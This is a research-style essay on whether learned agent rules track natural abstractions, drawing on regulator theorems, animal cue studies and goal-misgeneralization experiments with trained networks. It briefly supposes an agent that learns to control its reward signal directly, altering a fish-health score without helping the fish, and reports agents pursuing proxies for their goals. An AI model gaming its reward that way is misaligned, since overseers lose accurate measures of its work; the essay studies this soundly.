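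Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their proof shows only that the best regulators, if they contain no unnecessary noise, behave as if they first worked out the system's state and then chose an output. The proof assumes that the regulator sees this state perfectly, and it counts any regulator whose output is a function of the state as a "model", even a device that merely copies its input.

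Wentworth's own version, which others have called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, adds a memory. The agent receives some information $X$ about a system whose state is $S$. It stores a summary $M$ of $X$ and discards the rest. Later it receives further information $Y$, which determines the task it faces, and it chooses an action using only $M$ and $Y$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent's decisions maximise expected utility.
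- Information arrives in more than one batch, so the agent must keep the earlier information until it decides.
- The agent stores as little information as it can while still making the best decisions.
- The possible tasks are varied enough. Whenever two values of $X$ would give the agent different beliefs about $S$, there is some task for which the best strategy differs.

Under these conditions, the agent stores exactly its beliefs about $S$, in some code:

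$$M(x) = M(x') \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(S \mid x) = P(S \mid x')$$

In the proof, if two observations lead to the same beliefs, they lead to the same decision problem for every task, so storing the difference between them would waste memory. If they lead to different beliefs, some task requires different actions, so the agent must be able to tell them apart. Wentworth also assumes, mainly to simplify the proof, that there is only one best strategy.

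Suppose the tank's controller reads its four sensor cells at noon and receives the owner's target temperature at one o'clock, with the water temperature unchanged in between. Readings of 22, 23, 23 and 24°C give the same information about the tank's temperature as four readings of 23°C, so the controller needs to store only the average. If the owner could only ever ask whether the water was below 23.5°C, the tasks would not be varied enough to require the average, and a single bit would be enough.

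Whether limited memory produces natural summaries under this theorem depends on the choice of $S$. If $S$ includes the temperature of every cell, and the owner might ask about any of them, the controller must store all four readings separately. The theorem leads to the average only when later tasks are about the tank as a whole, or about a part the controller didn't observe. For example, if the controller sees the fifty cells in the left half and later has to act on the right half, it should store the left half's average. This matches Wentworth's original idea that an abstraction keeps the information relevant at a distance.

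So the theorem best supports the claim about limited learners when they observe one part of the world and later act on another. This is common, although real learners are never exactly optimal and rarely store only the minimum.

### What results about world-models leave open

*General agents contain world models* showed, without assuming limited memory, that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a model of its environment. The proof gives algorithms for extracting this model from the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to incomplete observation and randomness. This setting is closer to the tank, where the controller receives input from only four cells.

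But a model that an observer can extract from behaviour may not exist as a separate part of the agent. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) similarly argues that Conant and Ashby's theorem and a related principle in control theory both define "internal model" so permissively that the definition covers systems that don't use one. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* acknowledges that neither the original theorem nor its simpler repairs establish anything about internal structure. The Gooder Regulator theorem does describe what the agent stores, but it doesn't specify how the agent encodes it.

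Researchers in artificial life have also built many simple agents that seem to do their tasks without an internal model. These agents are consistent with the Gooder Regulator theorem if each agent's range of tasks is too narrow to meet the theorem's fourth condition.

Even a real, separate world-model might contain no useful summaries. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. The results also don't show how an agent's behaviour divides into rules or which nodes each rule uses.

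### From summaries to rules

Suppose the agent does have a node for the water's temperature. *Value Formation* assumes that the process that shapes the agent is greedy, so it keeps only small changes that immediately improve performance. This favours rules that use existing nodes. A rule can start using the temperature node after one change, while a rule over a hundred separate cells might need a hundred changes, many of which would bring little improvement by themselves. A rule that uses the temperature node also benefits whenever the agent improves its estimate of the temperature.

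This reasoning seems plausible, but the summaries in a world-model help to predict the environment, whereas rules are selected for the reward they bring. If warm water harmed the fish more when it was also salty, the best rule would track a combination of temperature and salt. Ruthenis's wording allows for this, since a heuristic may use models built out of natural abstractions. But the claim rules out fewer heuristics as it allows more of these combinations.

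### Different needs and different senses

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood argues that when two systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and a tarantula could never learn the concept "Bulgaria". Honeybees recognise a dance that shows where nectar is, but people had to study bees for years to understand it.

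Harwood's clearest example is a game on a board of 36 pixels, each black or white. An agent moves a cursor around the board and can change the colour of the pixel under it. Its score is the number of black pixels in the top half plus the number of white pixels in the bottom half. An agent with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each pixel and never needs the concept of a half. An agent with little memory does better with a short program that uses "top half" and "bottom half". If the score instead rewards white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle, an otherwise identical agent will use "edge" and "middle".

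The board starts each round in a random arrangement. If the pixels are independent, they share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant. "Top half" is therefore a useful category but not a natural abstraction of the board. One commenter similarly argued that these categories belong to the scoring rule and not to the board. This defends the hypothesis about natural abstractions but weakens the argument about heuristics, because the agent's rules would still depend on "top half". Limited memory gives an agent short rules, but these match natural abstractions only if its reward also depends on natural abstractions.

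A defender of the hypothesis replied that a lack of convergence between agents with different goals would count against it, as long as those goals encouraged fairly general abilities and the agents achieved them. The defender argued that different senses only delay convergence. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but found both concepts useful once they had the right instruments. An agent could avoid abstractions by reasoning about every low-level detail, or it could use a bad abstraction and make mistakes. On the defender's account, reasoning that is correct and takes little computation uses natural abstractions.

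This defence is reasonable for general agents, and it holds even for some very specific goals. Someone who wants to predict where one molecule of a gas will be tomorrow gains almost nothing from knowing more about the gas today than the usual summaries, because collisions scramble the other details. But heuristics are narrow by design. The same defender predicted only that narrow or less capable agents would typically use some subset of the natural abstractions, with more overlap between agents that have similar goals and senses. So two controllers with different sensors and reward histories might both track natural abstractions without sharing any.

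Harwood suggested looking for a theorem showing that any agent that achieves its goals must use a particular set of abstractions. Such a theorem would support the argument much more directly than existing results do.

### Do the theorems imply convergence?

In 2023, critics of Wentworth's programme identified several gaps between its theorems and its claims, and Wentworth accepted most of them. One was that the theorems described an infinite limit, while everyday abstractions matter at limited distances. For example, the speed of a spinning gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Some other results were only sketches. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper fixes much of this by proving its theorems for a finite number of parts and giving explicit limits on the errors.

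Which natural latents an agent finds still depends on how it divides up the world. Suppose one agent describes a tank by the average temperatures of its left and right halves, and another uses the mean of those two temperatures and the difference between them. Each description can be converted into the other. The tank's temperature is an approximate natural latent between the two halves, but the mean and the difference are independent, so their natural latent is a constant.

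Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world and rules out variables that mix distant places. The critics weren't convinced, because physicists often describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances between them. The reply seems stronger for an agent like the tank's controller, whose sensors each measure one place.

Another gap is that information theory treats an encrypted temperature as equivalent to the temperature itself, as long as someone could in principle decrypt it. A simple heuristic can compare a number with 23.5, but it can't break a cipher. So two agents could encode the same natural latent so differently that a rule copied from one would be useless in the other. The 2025 paper doesn't address this because it still measures only information. It also doesn't show that any learning process will find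 a natural latent, which would require results about how many examples and how much computation a learner needs.

### Convergence at one scale

Convergence might also hold only among agents that deal with the world at similar scales. Physicists use different theories for different scales, and the objects in one theory don't always have clear counterparts in another. Even the standard derivation of temperature from the motion of molecules requires someone to choose which detailed states to group together. On this view, people and AI systems might share abstractions because both use data that people collected with instruments designed for human purposes.

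The conditions in cell 17 could matter more to a microbe there than the average temperature of the tank. A defender can accept this and still hold that the microbe and the controller use different members of one set of natural abstractions, and that a sufficiently capable agent could learn them all. The objection is more serious if the theories for different scales don't fit together, because then there might be no single set to learn.

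The claim about heuristics doesn't require all agents to converge on the same abstractions. Two controllers that both measure and heat litres of water can usefully track the same temperature, whatever happens at other scales. This doesn't imply that an agent whose sensors and actions work at a very different scale would track it too.

### Why a rule may settle on a proxy

A rule can track the wrong natural abstraction. In Ruthenis's model, the agent learns rules while its world-model is still growing outwards from the observation and action nodes. If the reward nodes are far away, the agent will find nearby nodes that correlate with reward long before it discovers the reward nodes. In the tank, the temperature is close to the heater, while the health of the fish is further away and also depends on other things.

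Ruthenis argues that the earlier rule then becomes almost impossible to replace, because rules that have earned more credit carry more weight in conflicts. Suppose the fish can earn 100 points a day: 90 for temperature, 5 for food and 5 for freedom from disease. If it gets half the food and disease points by chance, a rule that controls only temperature earns 95 points, compared with 100 for a rule that controls health directly, through all three.

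After 200 days with 90 points of credit a day, the temperature rule has a weight of 18,000. The new rule gets credit only for what it adds, which is at most 5 points a day. It would need almost ten years to reach 18,000, and the old rule's weight would keep growing meanwhile. So the agent controls a proxy for the fish's health, even after its world-model includes health itself.

This outcome depends on how the agent assigns credit. If it put each rule in sole control for a while and compared the results, it would eventually settle on the better one. With daily scores that vary by about 20 points, the 5-point difference would become reasonably clear after about 130 days under each rule. Ruthenis recognised that proxies wouldn't become entrenched if the agent readily replaced its rules with slightly better ones, but thought that such an agent would probably learn to control the reward signal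 directly. In the tank, this would mean altering the health score without helping the fish.

*Value Formation* adds two reasons why selection might not correct a proxy. The reward may depend on something the agent has no concept of, as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. And a greedy process won't replace a working set of rules with a direct pursuit of reward if this would discard the knowledge in those rules and make the agent perform worse at first. It also points out that an agent examining such a rule would find only the proxy, since the rule's machinery deals with nothing else. If the owner had to warm the tank to 30°C to cure a disease, a rule targeting 25°C would work against the treatment.

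Entrenchment also weakens the argument that rules come to depend on natural abstractions. The agent's earliest rules respond to raw sensor readings, because it has no world-model yet. Suppose an early rule uses just one sensor cell, and the agent loses one point a day for each squared degree of error in the water's temperature. Using all four sensor cells would reduce the expected loss from 0.8 points a day to about 0.24, a gain of only about a tenth of what the rule for fish health could add. If the rule for fish health can't displace the temperature rule, a four-cell rule can hardly displace a single-cell rule. The argument works only if the agent replaces its rules easily enough to reach good summaries but not easily enough to abandon proxies.

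### When the agent rewrites its world-model

Natural latents might make rules more stable when an agent replaces its world-model, since a rule could otherwise lose the node it depends on. Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents can explain why scientific concepts survive a change of theory, as Newton's account of gravity survives as an approximation within Einstein's. Their translation theorem proves that, under certain assumptions, a natural latent in the old model is a function of the latent in the new one. This suggests that a rule attached to a natural latent could in principle keep its input, though they do not prove this about heuristics.

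Suppose the tank's controller learns that temperature comes from the motion of molecules. Its predictions about the cells stay the same, and the new model still determines the temperature. But if the new model stores the temperature in a different place or a different code, something still has to reconnect the rule to it. A rule that uses a raw sensor reading might keep working more easily, because the agent can change its model without changing its sensors.

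The assumption that both models make the same predictions is a bigger problem. Agents often rewrite their models because the old predictions were wrong. If the controller discovers that the pump stops every night, it will predict different temperatures for the two halves of the tank, and the theorem will no longer guarantee a translation.

Ruthenis was also less optimistic in *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*. Suppose an agent learned to collect pixelated gold coins in a video game and then starts to operate in the real world. It has to redefine its goal using the concepts it finds there, and it may keep only an approximation of the new definition to save memory. If its method of abstraction is "leaky", meaning that its abstractions keep traces of the concepts they were built from, the new goal may be distorted in ways the agent doesn't notice.

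Hu (2025) argues in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that human concepts have no fixed boundaries and repeatedly split and merge as people learn more. For example, Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later recognised both as the planet Venus. Hu proposes that concepts compete to explain new information, and that the one with the shorter description takes it over.

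Merging two concepts need not do much harm to a rule that uses one of them. Someone who used the morning star to tell when dawn was near could keep doing so after learning that it was Venus. Splitting one concept into two can do more harm. If the controller starts to model the water as two layers, the rule can still be applied to their average, but keeping that average steady no longer protects the fish.

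## What animals, people and trained networks respond to

When a surface cue is accurate, a rule that depends on the cue produces the same behaviour as one that depends on the object itself. An experimenter can tell which rule is in use by separating the cue from the object. Suppose someone holds an ice pack against the tank's sensor while the rest of the water stays at 25°C. A controller whose rule depends on the raw reading will switch the heater on, but one whose rule depends on the water's temperature may leave it off, because its model implies that 100 litres can't lose several degrees in a minute and that the reading must be wrong.

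Behaviour that follows the object in such a test supports Ruthenis's claim, while behaviour that follows the cue is only partial evidence against it, because a cue is often an object too. A red patch on a bird's beak, for example, is made of countless specks of pigment but can be summarised briefly by its colour, size and position. A rule that responds to the patch instead of the bird uses a proxy, but it still responds to a natural summary. Stronger evidence against the claim would be learned rules that depend on long lists of separate cases, or on things with no natural summary, such as whether the tank has an odd or even number of cells. Most available experiments show which of two objects a rule follows, and only a few give evidence about whether it follows an object at all.

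### Gull chicks and the red patch

A herring gull chick gets food by pecking at its parent's beak, which prompts the parent to regurgitate. The beak is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen presented young chicks with cardboard heads that had patches of various colours, and counted the pecks. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which hardly resembled a head. Biologists call such an exaggerated stimulus "supernormal".

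The preference for red that Tinbergen reported does not match his original data, in which chicks pecked more at a head with a black patch than at one with a red patch. Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, obtained the original data sheets and models and found discrepancies with the published accounts, according to Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of his. Tinbergen had presented the red-patched head more often than the others. He later decided that this had distorted the result, and he adjusted his figures without repeating the experiment.

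In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the models to run both the experiment Tinbergen did and the one he later described. The red patch was the chicks' favourite when they saw every model equally often, but not when they saw it more often than the others. The chicks had lost interest in the head they saw most, so Tinbergen's guess was right, although he had never collected the data to support it.

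Tinbergen and Perdeck also took their chicks from the nest after hatching, so some had already seen a parent and may have been fed. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, avoided this problem by hatching eggs of a related species in an incubator. She tested 31 chicks that were about a day old. The striped red rod received 21.7 pecks per 30 seconds, a card model of a gull's head in profile 17.1, and a model of the head from below 16.2. She included the view from below to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's suggestion that the rod appeals to chicks because a chick crouching in the nest first sees the beak from underneath, where the red patch looks long and thin. The chicks pecked at this model no more than at the profile, which gives little support to that explanation.

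The realism of the head seemed to matter little. Chicks that Ross-Smith borrowed from the colony pecked at a flat card head about as often as at a real one (17.3 and 17.1 pecks). In another test, rearranging the features of the beak made no significant difference, but the test used only nine chicks, too few to rule out a modest effect. White stripes had a large effect. Ten chicks given a choice between a plain red strip and one with three white stripes, each 3 mm wide, pecked at the striped one an average of 16.3 times and at the plain one 1.4 times.

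Ross-Smith describes earlier experiments in which chicks' responses to the separate features of a beak added up to their response to the whole. A chick that adds up features in this way can prefer an exaggerated fake, such as a rod, to a real beak. This does no harm in a nest, where the fake never appears. A chick that used the same features as evidence of a parent should behave differently, because the rod's missing head would be evidence against one. So a newly hatched chick's pecking seems to depend on cues and not on whether a parent is there.

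In an earlier experiment that Ross-Smith cites, however, chicks made begging calls at models that resembled real heads but were fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. The experimenters concluded that the chicks took the rod for food. Young gulls eat worms, insect larvae and small fish, which can be long, reddish and ringed. Ross-Smith found some evidence for this, since her chicks chose food that shared the rod's stripes, colour or thinness. But she could not rule out that the preference for the rod is an accidental by-product of the chicks' nervous system. If the rod looks like an excellent worm to the chicks, the famous result compares their responses to two objects and doesn't show that they ignore objects.

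Chicks of related species also respond strongly to particular cues. According to *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, tern chicks peck more at a beak with a black tip, the winter colour, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season. They also peck more at the head of a fish than at its tail, which helps them swallow it head first. They tell the two ends apart by the pattern of the eye and the tail fin, not by the shape of the head and tail. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that a standard model beak drew significantly more pecks than a short or rounded one, but not significantly more than a very long, thin one. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that the size of the patch on a dummy head strongly influenced how intensely chicks begged, even within the range found in nature.

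A chick's pecking is a heuristic in Ruthenis's sense, and close to a pure reflex. Hungry chicks beg more than fed ones, so the undesirable state seems to be hunger, which the chick corrects by acting on the beak it pecks. This fits Ruthenis's description of an object and its undesirable state only loosely, because the undesirable state is not a state of the beak.

### Following things that move and things that pour

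A chick can rely on a cue because its parent's beak looks different from everything else in the nest. Experiments on multiple-object tracking remove such cues. A screen shows several identical items, and the experimenter marks some of them as targets. All the items then move unpredictably, and at the end the viewer has to pick out the targets. The viewer can do this only by having followed them, because they look the same as the other items.

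People can track about four or five targets at once. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* points out that this logically requires matching each target with itself from one moment to the next. Yet in the experiments it reports, people were poor at recalling which target was which, even when they had tracked them all successfully. So people can keep track of an object with a very short summary, perhaps little more than "this is a target, and it is here".

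*Attentive tracking of objects versus substances* (vanMarle and Scholl, 2003) found that viewers could easily track four out of eight items that moved as solid objects. They couldn't track items that poured from one place to another like a liquid, even when these took the same paths at the same speeds. Viewers could track items that changed shape and loose collections of separate pieces, so an item didn't have to be rigid or in one piece. They couldn't track the pouring items because each one stretched out towards its new place and then contracted into it, which made its location ambiguous.

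This fits the idea of an object as a cluster with a short summary. A moving square, like the wooden chair, has one position that summarises all its parts. While an item pours, part of it is in the old place and part in the new one, so no single position describes both. But this is an interpretation after the fact. VanMarle and Scholl didn't test natural latents, and an ambiguous location would also confuse a much simpler mechanism that follows a point. Their viewers had no state to correct, so the experiment concerns only the tracking half of Ruthenis's claim.

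Infants show a similar difference. Rips and Hespos (2015), reviewing earlier experiments, note that infants can keep count of up to three solid objects after the objects go out of sight, but lose count of piles of sand hidden in the same way. The difference doesn't seem to come from language. Cacchione (2014) compared speakers of Swiss German, which marks the distinction between objects and substances, with speakers of Japanese, which doesn't. If grammar shaped tracking, the Japanese speakers might have been better at following substances, but language had no effect. Cacchione concluded that the priority of objects is universal, but two languages are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

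A substance that isn't an object for one rule can still be an object for another. If someone pours the fish tank's water from one bucket into another, its location is ambiguous for a few seconds, but its temperature hardly changes. A rule about temperature could therefore track the water during the pour, even though a rule about position would not.

### How people describe causes

Tracking is largely automatic, but people also choose summaries deliberately when they explain why something happened. Kinney and Lombrozo distinguish two ways to shorten a causal description. Someone explaining a toddler's tantrums can use coarser values, such as whether the child napped instead of for how many minutes, or can leave out a variable, such as the time of day. Their first two experiments tested whether people like shorter descriptions and how much information they will give up for them. The third ruled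 out a rival explanation. The last two studied people who had a decision to make, first by asking them to judge causal claims and then by examining how they represent the causes.

Kinney and Lombrozo found no sign that people treat coarser values differently from missing variables. People's general preference for short descriptions supports the idea that they think in summaries. It gives less support to the idea that the environment alone determines which summaries they use, because the preference depended on what the person had to decide.

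Kinney and Lombrozo assume that people have a fragmented, revisable causal picture rather than a complete causal model, and build a more definite model from it when a question requires one. If this is right, a person's answer in an experiment may come from a model built on the spot, while the rules that guide their everyday behaviour could depend on other variables.

### The coin and the cheese

With trained networks, experimenters can control the whole history of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

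The agent had received reward only for the coin, so it had learned a proxy. It's less clear whether that proxy was an object. The agent may have learned to reach the end of the level, which is an object in the sense used here, or to keep going right, which refers only to a direction. Both would produce much the same behaviour. Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't following it, but doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

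In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Turner and colleagues looked inside a similar network. Langosco's team had trained it to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right. Turner and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's position. A channel is a grid of numbers inside the network, where each number corresponds roughly to an area of the maze.

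The researchers then changed these channels without changing the picture of the maze. In some tests they copied in the values the network produced when the cheese was elsewhere, and in others they set a high value by hand at a place they chose. The mouse often headed for the new place, although the picture showed no cheese there. They could only partly control where the mouse went, and some places worked better than others.

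The mouse-and-cheese experiment is probably the closest experimental match to Ruthenis's picture. The network has internal variables for the cheese's position, and intervening to change them changes what the mouse does. The position is also stored redundantly, in several channels. But the experiment covers only one network in a very simple world. Every piece of cheese looks the same, so the channels could be detecting a patch of yellow, which can be explained without a theory of abstraction. The mouse also tends to go to the top right, and this separate influence on its behavior doesn't depend on cheese.

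### Predicting orbits and adding numbers

More recent experiments ask what a network has learned when it predicts something well. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of further training on a related task, which was to output the force of gravity on a planet. In Newton's theory this force is

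$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have found the new task easy. It did badly. When Vafa and colleagues looked for the formula that best matched its answers, they did not get Newton's law, and they got different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

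The network may still have had natural summaries, since it received positions as its input, and a planet's position and velocity already summarise an enormous number of atoms. An orbit also repeats, so someone can predict it without knowing about forces, as astronomers did before Newton. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately in one task without learning the variable that a physicist would use for all tasks.

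Similarly, a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello seemed to treat two different boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves. A summary that keeps only the legal next moves isn't closed, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones two turns later. The network works without a closed summary because it receives the whole list of past moves at every turn. Unlike the tank's controller, it doesn't have to update a summary from one turn to the next.

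Arithmetic is a harder case for the claim. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), traced how several language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. They found many neurons that each respond to a numerical pattern and raise the probability of the answers that fit it. They did not find a general procedure, like the one children learn for adding in columns, or a simple table of memorised answers. To take an invented example, when the sum is 47 + 36, one neuron might favour every answer from 80 to 89 and another might favour every answer that ends in 3, so only 83 gets support from both.

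These neurons resemble the competing heuristics in Ruthenis's later model, whose combined strengths determine the action. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled the neurons associated with a particular sum, the model's accuracy on it fell more than when they disabled the same number of other important neurons, so the rules do contribute to the answer. But each rule checks a short condition, such as a range, rather than the state of an object called "the sum". The correct answer emerges only when the conditions overlap.

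This doesn't clearly refute the claim, because a range of numbers is itself a coarse summary. Numbers in a sum are also a poor place to look for natural latents, because the two numbers are usually unrelated and changing one digit of either changes the answer, as with the ten-digit code on the fish feeder. The experiment does show that a network can perform well by combining many partial rules. An observer who saw only its correct answers might wrongly conclude that it had a single variable for the quantity.

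### Do networks converge?

If natural abstractions come from the environment, separately trained networks should represent it in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, and that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Their main test used pictures with captions. They compared each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision network with its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured what fraction matched. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision networks. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

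Stronger evidence came in 2025 from networks that process only text. Each network turns a passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and different networks give the same passage different embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues learned to translate one network's embeddings into another's without any passage that both had encoded. This was possible only because the networks arrange passages in similar ways. However, all the networks learned from human writing, so the similarity might come from the writing rather than the world it describes.

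Other work suggests that some of the reported convergence comes from how it is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, where no real correspondence remains. Much of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, including between pictures and text. Two networks might therefore both represent a spaniel as similar to a terrier, but differ in how they relate dogs as a whole to furniture.

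Networks with the same output can differ greatly inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. People bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing images they found interesting, and the researchers trained others by the standard method to draw the same images. In a bred network that draws a skull, changing one connection could open or close the mouth, whereas changes to the trained network mostly distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. These networks are tiny and unusual, and because each learned only one image, training didn't require a reusable "mouth". But the comparison shows that good performance alone doesn't guarantee a sensible division into parts.

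There is also new theoretical work on when convergence should happen. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, models a world-model as a transducer, a system with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations. Two networks never learn from exactly the same data, so Cifuentes asks whether two transducers that make slightly different predictions must have a similar structure. The answer depends on the type of transducer:

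- For ordinary transducers it is no. Even some simple patterns of observations have implementations that remain far apart, however one allows for small errors.
- For linear transducers, whose states are points in a space and whose updates are linear, the answer is yes under certain conditions. If a pattern needs only a finite number of dimensions, the smallest transducers for all sufficiently similar patterns map onto the smallest one for that pattern. The error in this mapping is at most proportional to the difference in predictions.
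- For predictive transducers, in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state, a similar result holds under mild further assumptions.

This is more encouraging than the earlier example of Alice, Bob and the million-bit channel. But the guarantee covers only sufficiently small differences, and the size of the error also depends on the pattern. The guarantee helps explain convergence in real networks only if they contain the smallest transducers of the right type. Cifuentes cites experiments that found something like predictive transducers inside networks, but knows of none that found linear ones, even though one might expect networks to favor them.

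All of this concerns what networks represent, and it doesn't show that their rules use the same representations. In a 2023 case study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to find a target with a particular colour and shape, then offered them one item with the right colour and another with the right shape. Changing only the random starting point of the training could change which item an agent preferred. Many of the agents had learned to detect the target through one of the three colour channels in the image, and the choice of channel was arbitrary. Agents with the same senses, reward and world therefore acquired different rules.

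### When experience separates the cue from the object

In that study, colour and shape always occurred together during training, so an agent had no reason to prefer one cue to the other. One remedy is to separate the cues during training, which Langosco and colleagues tried with CoinRun by placing the coin at random in some training levels. The agent ignored the coin less often in the test as the share of these levels increased, and even a small share made a clear difference.

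This result doesn't show that an agent will give up a proxy it already has. Each agent encountered moved coins from the start of its training, so the habit of running right never built up the large lead in credit that makes a rule so hard to replace in Ruthenis's model. Training an agent with the coin at the end and only then starting to move it would test that argument better.

Gull chicks come closer to this test, because they hatch with a rule and then learn from being fed. Ross-Smith found that heavier chicks from the colony, which were probably older, pecked more at a real head and less at a flat one. She thought they had probably learned what their parents looked like, although weight is only a rough guide to age. She also describes experiments in which food changed the preference directly. Experimenters trained chicks to peck most at models of another species' head, and a black-headed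 gull chick raised by kittiwake parents had a kittiwake chick's preferences within three days. Laughing gull chicks pecked much less at a model head if they regularly saw it without getting food.

So an inherited rule can change quickly once the cue stops predicting food, though a chick learns to prefer a new model only if the model already attracts some pecks. The inherited preference also came from evolution, not from the chick's own rewards, so it may not be entrenched in the way Ruthenis had in mind. The declining response to unrewarded heads could also be partly due to the loss of interest that affected Tinbergen's data.

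Variety in training seems to help networks too. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of game levels. Agents trained on few levels could memorise what to do, and their internal features were hard to interpret. Those trained on many levels did better on new ones, and more of their features corresponded to recognisable things such as coins, enemies and platforms. Hilton and colleagues suggested that recognisable features appear at a given level of abstraction only when the training data are varied enough at that level. But their agents, too, always found the coin at the end of the level, so an agent can have an internal feature for the coin and still follow a rule that ignores it.

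How quickly an agent learns the difference also depends on how often the cue misleads it and how much each error lowers its score. Suppose something disturbs the fish tank's sensor on one day in a hundred, and a rule that trusts the reading loses ten points on that day. A rule that tracks the water itself then scores only 0.1 points a day more on average. If daily scores vary by about 20 points, as before, a controller that compared only the two averages would need roughly 325,000 days under each rule to be reasonably sure which was better. If it could recognise the disturbed days and compare scores on those alone, it would need only about 33 of them under each rule. But to recognise them, it needs some way of detecting that the reading doesn't match the water.
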